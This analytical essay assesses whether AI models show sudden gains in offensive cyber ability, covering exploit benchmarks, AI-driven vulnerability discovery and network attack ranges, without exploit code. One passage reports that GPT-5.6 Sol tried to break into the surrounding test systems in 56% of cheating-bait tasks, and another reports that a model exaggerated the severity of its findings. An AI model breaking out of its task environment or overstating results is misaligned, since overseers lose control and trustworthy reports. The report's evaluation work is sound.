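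If an ability depends on such a component, one could watch for the component instead of the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 small models that were identical except for their random seeds. He recorded when each model formed a component that looks back at the previous token, and used that time to predict when the model would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The predicted order was almost exactly right, and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared.

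But the component alone could give false alarms. In an artificial language where looking back one token was useful in itself, the component appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. A stricter rule that was also based on how the ability works gave no false alarms. Howe limits his claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors are already known. A developer who wanted a similar warning for exploit writing would first have to identify the components it depends on.

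Howe's test is unusual because he committed to his predictions before he had the data. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all the evidence for early-warning signals is retrospective. Researchers start with an ability a model already has, work out what produced it, then search saved earlier versions of the model for the first trace. Such work can show that a warning sign existed, but not that anyone would have recognised it in time, or how often the same sign appears when no new ability follows.

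## Turning known flaws into working exploits

Claims that a model is the first to succeed are easier to check for exploit writing than for most other security skills, because testers can give old and new models the same known flaw and a computer can confirm whether each exploit works. Three public tests do this, at increasing difficulty. The goal is a crash in CyberGym, code execution with the standard defences off in ExploitGym, and code execution with those defences on in ExploitBench, which also gives credit for partial progress.

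### From a crash to code execution

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites 20% as the best score in the paper that introduced CyberGym. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 74% by Epoch AI's figures, and Claude Mythos Preview was close to the ceiling two months later. This rise is fast, but it is a gain of degree, because a model that scored 20% could already crash a fifth of the programs.

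*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. The model must then exploit the flaw to execute code on a separate target. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model gets one attempt of up to two hours per flaw.

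The table shows, for five of the models, the number of flaws on which each succeeded. The first column of results includes exploits that used a different flaw from the one in the task. For the last column, Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences and reran each model on the tasks it had already solved.

| Model | Code execution through any flaw | Through the given flaw | Through the given flaw, defences on |
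|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |

With the defences off, Opus 4.6 exploited about 2% of the flaws, GPT-5.4 exploited 6%, and Mythos Preview exploited 17%. That is a large gain, but the older models could already do the task occasionally.

The relative gaps between the same models' scores are much wider with the defences on. GPT-5.5 exploited about twice as many flaws as GPT-5.4 without defences, but seven times as many with them. Opus 4.6 exploited some flaws without defences, but none with them. We should expect this if each defence adds a step to the attack, because small advantages at each step multiply. So whether ExploitGym shows a first success depends partly on whether its developers switch the defences on.

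Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on which exploits count. It is only 226 to 210 if exploits through any flaw are included. In the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three areas, GPT-5.5 led 22 to 12, and no other model exploited more than one flaw.

Differences in instructions and persistence favoured some models over others. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and ran the tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The extra file seems unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, though it could explain some of its much smaller lead over GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit.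 It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6.

Given six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 produced nearly all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones well after two hours. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6 could not have matched Mythos Preview with a larger budget. However, Wang and colleagues did not test many separate attempts, which would let an attacker try a different approach each time.

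Nobody knows exactly how many of the 898 flaws allow code execution, because ExploitGym has no complete set of solutions. Its developers estimate that 60–70% do. Together, the models exploited 239 flaws, counting the six-hour runs. If that estimate is right, more than half of the exploitable flaws were not exploited by any model.

### Code execution with the defences on

Lee and Brumley's test is smaller and stricter than ExploitGym. It has 41 flaws, all in V8, and for each one Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit. The bounty matters for the argument about first success because it means specialists had treated the task as hard and valuable without reference to any AI model's results.

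The model receives the patch, which reveals where the flaw is. It then has 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The 16 rungs of the ladder fall into five stages:

- reaching the flawed code (2 rungs)
- triggering the flaw, for example by causing a crash (3)
- controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a defence that confines the damage to V8's own area of memory (4)
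- gaining control outside the sandbox (5)
- taking over the program, up to arbitrary code execution (2)

A program, not a language model, checks each rung. It repeats the check three times with different memory layouts and gives no credit to exploits that work only some of the time. Reaching the top rung does not give control over the whole computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over a single browser tab.

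Lee and Brumley gave nine models three runs at each flaw. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached each stage at least once.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
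| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

The other two models, both open-weight, also scored zero in the last two columns.

This is much better evidence of a first success than a model failing ten attempts, because each model had 123 runs. A model with an average success rate above about 2.4% on these flaws would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding once. Mythos Preview's successes were also repeatable. On the typical flaw it could exploit at all, it achieved code execution in two of the three runs.

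On one flaw, GPT-5.5 reached every rung except code execution, and it reached that too when Lee and Brumley ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The official leaderboard of 18 May, which the blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) summarises, credits GPT-5.5 with achieving code execution twice. The same leaderboard credits Mythos Preview with 21 successes, because its count combines the standard runs with runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going.

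These results also bear on whether the older models could have succeeded with a larger budget. Despite the cap on turns, Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 on average, while GPT-5.5's cost about $10 in Codex, so one Mythos Preview run cost as much as about twenty GPT-5.5 runs. Twenty runs per flaw might have given GPT-5.5 several more exploits, but they would have added none if it could exploit only one or two unusually easy flaws.

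Lee and Brumley think the weaker models had reached a limit in their reasoning. They point out that these models' failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn cap, which they would have done if the models had run out of turns. They also say that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their own averages don't support this. Mythos Preview took an average of 63 turns to reach the flawed code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to gain control outside it. The first argument is better, but it is about longer runs and doesn't show whether more runs would help.

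### Whether partial credit makes the rise look smooth

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden gains often come from all-or-nothing scoring. ExploitBench allows a direct check because it scores the same runs both as all-or-nothing and by partial progress up a ladder of 16 rungs. According to Epoch AI, the ladder score is the average share of rungs that a model reaches. A run that achieves code execution counts as reaching all 16.

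On the May leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 rungs and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.5. Mythos Preview's score was less than twice as high, but it produced about ten times as many working exploits. Those exploits raised its average, since each one earns full marks. If about 36 of its 123 runs ended in code execution, as the typical rate of two in three implies, its other runs averaged about seven rungs, which is still more than GPT-5.5's overall average.

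Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 grew at each stage in the table above. It triggered 37 flaws, compared with 27 for GPT-5.5, a factor of 1.4. It gained control inside the sandbox on 95% of the flaws it triggered, compared with 48% for GPT-5.5, a factor of 2.0. It then got out of the sandbox on 60% of those, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5, a factor of 3.9. Multiplied together, these factors give the difference between GPT-5.5's 2 flaws and Mythos Preview's 21.

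So multiplication explains much, but not all, of the apparent jump. The sandbox was a particular obstacle for every model. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside it a combined 38 times but never got out in the standard runs. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 flaws and failed to on 14 others, making it the first model to get out more often than not. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no such boundary, but they looked only at the 21 flaws where the model had already escaped.

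How smoothly a ladder score rises also depends on where its designers put the rungs. Five of the 16 rungs cover reaching and triggering the flaw, which most leading models could often do. A model that triggered every flaw but got no further would score 31%. If the designers had given the early stages one rung each and divided the escape from the sandbox into ten, GPT-5.5 would have scored much lower, and Mythos Preview's lead would have looked larger.

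Successive models do seem to have advanced in stages. Cheng and colleagues found that no model before Opus 4.6, from February 2026, made any progress on controlling memory inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview, in April, was the first to escape it reliably. A tester tracking the intermediate stages in February would have known that models were getting closer to a working exploit, but couldn't have told from the scores whether the sandbox would hold for two months or two years. ExploitBench didn't come out until May, so this warning is visible only in hindsight.

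The gap between the two kinds of score remained in July, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. Its ladder score was 32%. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report, puts the leading US models at 76%.

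Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits, so refusals don't explain its score of zero. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the US models. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports a similar result on its own FrontierCyber suite, where Kimi K3 made meaningful progress on the tasks but produced no verified solution.

The open-weight models' zero shouldn't reassure anyone for long, though. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, had a ladder score of 24%. Kimi K3 has since scored 32%, close to the 34% that GPT-5.5 scored in May, when it could exploit one or two of the flaws. The set-ups differed, so Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 may not be equally capable. Still, all-or-nothing scoring would show no progress among open-weight models until one succeeded.

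### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser came before ExploitBench and ExploitGym and showed an even larger contrast. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic asked it to turn them into exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic called the two exploits crude because they worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defences.

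Anthropic then turned the experiment into a benchmark for Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards a full exploit. The benchmark uses 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, according to *Firefox 147*, an online digest of Anthropic's documentation. At five attempts per group, Mythos Preview's success rate would be 72%. Even if it had needed a thousand attempts in total, the rate would be 18%, compared with 1% or less for Opus 4.6.

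Almost all of the 181 successes reportedly relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from. If so, the test mostly measures whether a model can recognise and exploit two particularly useful flaws. Learning to do that could raise its score from almost nothing to most of the total in one step. ExploitBench's 18 successes are more informative about exploit writing in general, because each involves a different flaw.

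The first experiment was also less structured than the second, and Anthropic ran both. But the difference in results is so large that reasonable corrections for this would leave most of it, and the independent tests show a difference in the same direction.

The Firefox result meets the definition of first success, since Opus 4.6 had almost no success, with two exploits in several hundred attempts. It does not qualify as beyond any budget, because those two exploits cost about $2,000 each, which many attackers could afford. Firefox exploits had been expensive and unreliable to produce, and Mythos Preview made them cheap and routine.

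### Old flaws and fresh ones

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September 2026, which implies that it achieved code execution on all 41 flaws. OpenAI got this result with the version of Astra that it offers to approved security testers, not with the standard product.

All 41 flaws are public, however, and people have published explanations of how to exploit some of them. A model trained on these explanations may be recalling a solution instead of working one out, a problem testers call contamination.

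Lee and Brumley argue that their scoring does not reward copying. The program that checks each exploit keeps changing the layout of memory, so exploits with fixed addresses fail. Models submitted 429 of these in the standard runs, and none earned credit. But a model could still earn credit by remembering the general plan of a published exploit and adapting it. Lee and Brumley accept that models drew on techniques learned in training, as a human specialist would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

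Two cases provide some direct evidence that the models were doing more than remembering. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview used an approach that Lee had discussed privately with the person who wrote an existing exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no information about this technique was public. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 exploited a V8 flaw that became known only after the model's training data ended. It succeeded with several defences off and failed when the researchers turned them back on.

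Contamination also doesn't easily explain Mythos Preview's lead in the spring. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out at about the same time, and their developers could draw on the same public explanations, yet neither model exploited any flaws in the standard runs. Contamination is a more serious concern for Astra. Lee and Brumley put ExploitBench's code online in May, along with full transcripts of the public models' attempts, so the training data for a model that finished training later could have included the test itself.

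OpenAI had the same concern and built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. It reports that Astra achieved code execution on these flaws much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. The 39% that noze gives for Astra on a version without historical flaws may refer to this set.

For the question of first success, the gap between the two models matters more than Astra's exact score. If Astra led only because it had memorized old solutions, its lead should have shrunk or vanished on new flaws. OpenAI reports that the lead remained large, but it built the set of flaws and ran the test, so the result needs independent confirmation.

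During the same test, Astra found two zero-days in V8 and used them as part of an exploit. This is stronger evidence against memorisation than the score, because there was no published account of these flaws to remember. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because an exploit that depends on an additional flaw doesn't show that the model could have exploited the given flaw alone. ExploitGym's judge rejects exploits that get in through a different flaw.

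A model might also get a high score by cheating. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and added tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and it still solved some of the tasks. This makes cheating a less likely explanation for Astra's results, though the test covered only the opportunities OpenAI thought to include.

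### Flaws that nobody has published

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) went further and tested models on flaws with no public solution. Four of the five pieces of software they used contained flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they built for the study. They scored the attacks attempted by seven combinations of model and scaffold from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

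The average attack score was about 0.36. In a separate part of the study, three older systems successfully attacked 77% to 96% of 209 flaws that were already public. The difference is not necessarily due to contamination.

Heldt and colleagues warn against this, because almost everything else about the two comparisons differed. No system took part in both. On the public flaws, systems were given crash reports and succeeded if they reproduced visible signs of an exploit. The private tasks had their own scoring rules. Difficulty alone could also produce a gap of this size, since average scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across the five private environments, none of which had a public solution.

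The study does provide evidence that models can attack flaws without a published solution to copy. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 on the private tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59. Heldt and colleagues add that even without a public solution, something relevant could still have been in the training data. But this would be a much weaker form of contamination than having read an explanation of the exploit.

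The models' ranking is harder to reconcile with the V8 results. Kimi K3, which had failed to exploit any of ExploitBench's flaws, averaged 0.52, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13. The later GPT-6 Sol, which the researchers used through OpenAI's programme for security work, averaged 0.12 over 17 attacks. The researchers did not test Astra. The scaffolds differed between models, and the researchers had chosen software from their own areas of expertise, so the tasks may have suited some models better than others. Until someone runs the same models with the same scaffold on both kinds of task, a model's rank on V8 flaws is a doubtful guide to how well it would exploit flaws elsewhere.

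## Finding unknown flaws: better models or more spending

Searches for unknown flaws are harder to compare than exploit tests, which give every model the same starting point. Claude Mythos Preview found a bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people and older tools had missed for 27 years. Claude Opus 4.6 might also have found it if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. To show that the bug was out of reach for earlier models, we would need evidence that they could not have found it at a realistic price.

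### Discovery before Mythos Preview

AI systems built on language models were finding zero-days well before 2026. In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the flawed code reached an official release. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven systems searched real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems, which combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, found most of the planted flaws and 18 others that were already in the software.

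The security startup AISLE has the most extensive public record from this period. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 23 zero-days and credited AISLE with finding 20 of them. Some were more than 25 years old, so a flaw's age alone isn't evidence that only the newest models could find it. These figures come from *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* by Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder. He has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the credits in the public advisories.

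The April release credited Anthropic with one flaw, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier using a system built on widely available models. At least that flaw, then, could be found with earlier models. The totals are less informative because they don't show how much either company spent on OpenSSL or whether Anthropic searched all of it.

### The surge around Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The project gave selected organisations access to the model to search their own software for flaws, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

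To look for the effect, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, had published as CVEs. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. Epoch AI (2026) later reported that it reached around 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

The increase continued into the summer. Poleg, whose dashboard covers 20 large technology vendors, counts 2,363 high and critical flaws in July 2026, up from 433 a year earlier. Microsoft's July update fixed 622 flaws, not counting 427 in the Chromium code that its browser uses (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). The August update fixed 418 (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*).

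The number of flaws on record depends on how much searching people do, how often a search succeeds, and how many of the results they publish. A better model raises the success rate, but Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching. The count would rise 3.6-fold if organisations searched twice as much and each search was 1.8 times as productive, or if they searched 3.6 times as much with last year's models.

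*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thousand runs on OpenBSD that produced the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total. At that price, the $100 million in credits would pay for 5,000 searches of the same size. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but, as the paper notes, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

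The timing doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview either. Poleg notes that the rise was already under way in February. According to Epoch AI's *Data on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026), some of that early rise may still be due to Mythos Preview, because some people were using it to find bugs before the announcement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started a similar partner programme on 7 May, so the later figures reflect two companies' models and two spending campaigns.

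CVE counts can also leave out much of the increase. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally, so 316 bugs fixed in Firefox 150 appear in the CVE catalogue as three entries. Many of the flaws that Glasswing partners had found by May were not yet public.

### Small models and the flaws Anthropic showcased

AISLE ran a more direct test, which Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE showed small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight models, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system. The OpenBSD bug was much harder, because it depends on what happens when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. One small open-weight model worked out the whole flaw, and another worked out most of it.

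One objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search. It isolated the flawed FreeBSD function, then told the models that the function handled network data and which value came from outside. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to finding a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the models did not have to search a whole codebase, but argues that a good scaffold could isolate the code in the same way.

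A scaffold can do this without knowing where the flaw is, by showing the model every function in turn. But the model must then avoid flagging the safe functions. After a reader raised the problem, AISLE tested six models three times each on the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a vulnerability.

Finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder than recognising one in isolated code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that flags all ten, along with two thirds of the safe ones, produces about 6,670 reports, of which one in 667 is right. Real code would produce somewhat fewer false reports, because most safe functions look less suspicious than one that has just been repaired.

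AISLE's follow-up, Fort's *System Over Model*, answers part of this objection. It describes a simple scanner in which a cheap model goes through a codebase file by file, notes what each file does, looks for flaws, and reviews its findings several times. On the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, five of the six models tested found it in at least two of three runs. On the patched version, five of the six did not report it in any of three runs. Much of the false-alarm problem therefore came from asking the question only once.

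AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Hundreds of candidate bugs survived the automatic review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that the system ranked highest. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of the resulting bugs, and the security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. Fort says all this work cost under $100, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws.

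That figure covers only the fees for using the models, not the people who examined the best candidates or the coding assistants that helped them. The tests on the showcased flaw also came after Anthropic had made it public, so AISLE knew which file to use and what a correct answer looked like. Even so, the results are strong evidence that cheaper models could have found the FreeBSD flaw. But Fort writes that the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL.

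### One flaw in curl

The main evidence against a leap in AI's ability to find unknown flaws comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the search for flaws on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and an earlier post. By May, AISLE and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of them for confirmed vulnerabilities. That month, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report.

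The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three others were false positives, and the fifth was a bug with no security consequences. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the model might be slightly better than earlier tools, but not by enough to make much difference.

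He also points out that the first tools found the easy bugs, which the developers then fixed, so the remaining bugs were harder for later tools to find. If Mythos Preview had scanned curl a year earlier, it might have found most of the 200 to 300 bugs itself. Comparing the tools by how many bugs each found therefore favours the ones that went first.

Later discoveries in curl weaken Epoch AI's explanation of the result, which was that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found there. By late May, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting to be published, a record for the project. At the end of June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed curl vulnerabilities. Most of these flaws were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it, since developers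 are unlikely to have added so many in a few weeks.

So the Mythos Preview scan missed plenty of flaws in curl. A more expensive search with the same model might have found more, and Stenberg expected further scans to do so. The curl results show that other AI systems could find flaws that one scan had missed, but they don't show the limit of what any of these models could find.

### From 22 Firefox flaws to 271

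The Firefox results give the opposite impression. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview found 271 that it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases these ratings on how a bug behaves, such as crashing the browser, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has built an exploit.

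Between the two releases, Mozilla also changed how it searched for flaws. After Anthropic's first findings in February, it built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing systems, so that a model could write and run a test for each suspected bug. It then ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, and connected them to its system for sorting and fixing bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them.

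The older model also benefited from the new techniques. Mozilla reports that Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with the new scaffold, including ones that required complex reasoning about how different parts of the browser interact. The *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers found dozens more after the first collaboration with Anthropic. The 22 flaws in Firefox 148 are therefore too low a baseline for Opus 4.6.

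Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, between 60 and 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The February rise came before Mozilla had shipped the 271 fixes. The roughly sixfold rise in April is harder to explain without a better model, but Mozilla was also expanding its pipeline, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. About 37 of the 423 fixes came from the pipeline running other models. This is weak evidence of those models' limits, because Mozilla had no reason to keep spending heavily on them once it had Mythos Preview.

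Firefox also still had flaws after the 271 fixes. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 that earlier AI testing had missed, according to Help Net Security. It may have found them because it is a better model, but another search would probably have found something whichever model ran it.

### False alarms and severity

A better model could also make discovery cheaper by raising fewer false alarms. If a search costs *c* per report, a person's review costs *r*, and a share *v* of the reports are real, then the cost per real flaw is

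(*c* + *r*)/*v*

Suppose a cheap model costs $10 per report and is right 20% of the time, while an expensive one costs $100 per report and is right 90% of the time. If a review costs $200 per report, finding each real flaw costs $1,050 with the cheap model and $333 with the expensive one. If a program can review the reports for free, the cheap model costs less per real flaw, $50 compared with $111. Figures that count only the cost of running the model, such as AISLE's $100, leave out the cost of review, which may be larger.

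Some results suggest that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, found 2,000 bugs with it and considered its false positive rate lower than that of human testers. Anthropic used it to scan open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% to be real.

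Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* warns that the reviewed reports were unlikely to be a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most promising ones first, the rest will have a higher false-alarm rate. Low false-alarm rates were also not new for flaws that a program can check. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 of the Opus 4.6 bug reports sent to Firefox described real bugs, because an existing tool detects memory errors reliably.

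The better evidence for progress comes from flaws without such a check. The security company XBOW tried Mythos Preview on the sandbox around Chrome's V8 engine. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that earlier approaches had produced many findings there but no real flaws, and that Mythos Preview found real ones. This could be a first success, but Ziegler doesn't say how much searching the earlier approaches did.

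The evidence is mixed on how well Mythos Preview judges the severity of flaws. Carlini and colleagues found that contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level in 98%. Epoch AI listed better judgement of severity among the model's real advantages. But when Help Net Security compared the model's ratings with the final ones for 27 published flaws, 14 didn't match, and 13 of those were higher than the final ones. Of the eight flaws the model rated "critical", only one kept that rating.

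The two samples may differ in difficulty, and the reviewers also knew different things. In one program, Mythos Preview described a flaw as critical, saying it would let an attacker interfere with other users' work. The maintainers rated its severity low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That kind of information is hard to get from source code. XBOW also found that the model tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings.

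### The same code at the same price

XBOW came closer than Mozilla or curl to a controlled comparison. It took open-source web applications with known flaws, restored the vulnerable versions, and gave each model up to 80 actions to find and demonstrate a flaw. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 40 of 100 flaws, a 42% reduction would mean Mythos Preview missed about 23.

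Running the older model again might achieve part of such a gain. If its misses were due to chance, a second independent attempt would reduce them from 40 to 16, fewer than Mythos Preview missed.

XBOW therefore also compared the models by cost. Mythos Preview was far more precise for a given number of tokens, but Anthropic had said it would cost five times as much as an Opus model. After adjusting for estimated cost, Ziegler found that Mythos Preview was no longer the best on XBOW's tests. He suggested that letting another model try several times may make more sense, and named GPT-5.5 as often the better choice. The comparison shows that Mythos Preview wasn't the cheapest way to find the flaws. It doesn't show that models from a year earlier could have found them, because GPT-5.5 appeared only weeks after Mythos Preview. The flaws were already public, so some models may have seen them in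 training.

In a larger comparison on current code at Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. At the highest level, where the model controls what the program does next, Mythos Preview succeeded on ten targets and the older models on none.

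Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so one of its runs costs as much as five Opus 4.6 runs of the same length. If Opus 4.6 had the same small chance of causing a crash at every entry point, five independent runs at each would produce crashes at about 1,200 of them, twice Mythos Preview's total. If it always succeeded at the same entry points, the total would stay below 300. We can't tell from one run at each entry point which case is closer to the truth.

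Opus 4.6's lack of successes at the highest level also doesn't prove that it could never succeed there. A model that fails 7,000 times could still have an average success rate of one in 2,300, and at that rate 35,000 runs would produce about 15 successes. The true rate is probably much lower, because Opus 4.6 reached even the third level only once. But the highest level tests exploitation as well as discovery, so even a very large gap between the models there wouldn't prove that the older one couldn't find the flaws.

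To settle the question, testers would need to give the old and new models the same code, with no fixes between searches. The code should contain flaws that nobody has published. Each model should have a scaffold adapted to it, and the budget should be in dollars and include the cost of review. The testers would then mix the reports, remove anything that identified the model, and have specialists judge which flaws were real and how serious they were.

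They would also have to repeat the older model's search at, say, ten and a hundred times the original budget, and check whether it finds the same flaws the newer model found. Counting the flaws isn't enough, because any search slows down once it has found the easy ones.

XBOW's test used known flaws, Anthropic's gave models equal numbers of runs instead of equal budgets, and AISLE's had no results from Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Mozilla is well placed to run a fairer comparison because it can change the model in its pipeline and keep everything else the same.

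## Attacking whole networks, and methods testers had not seen before

AISI's cyber ranges test how well AI models can attack whole networks, where finding and exploiting a flaw are only the first steps. The clearest claim that models have used a new method also comes from these ranges. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had carried out original security research during an attack, which it had not seen on any earlier range.

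### Two ranges with a planned route

In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the attacker must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company network. To do this, it has to exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that divide up the 32 steps. The first is an initial look around the network and the ninth is a full takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

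The later steps of the attack would take a human expert longer. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, estimates that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack. The best run in the study completed 22 steps, which would take the expert about 6 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. The remaining ten would average about 48 minutes each. These figures are rough, since AISI's April 2026 estimate for the whole attack was 20 hours.

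Cooling Tower is shorter, with seven steps, and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. The table shows how far models got on the two ranges.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 with 10 million tokens | Never | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 with 10 million tokens | Never | Never |
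| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 22 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 runs | Never |
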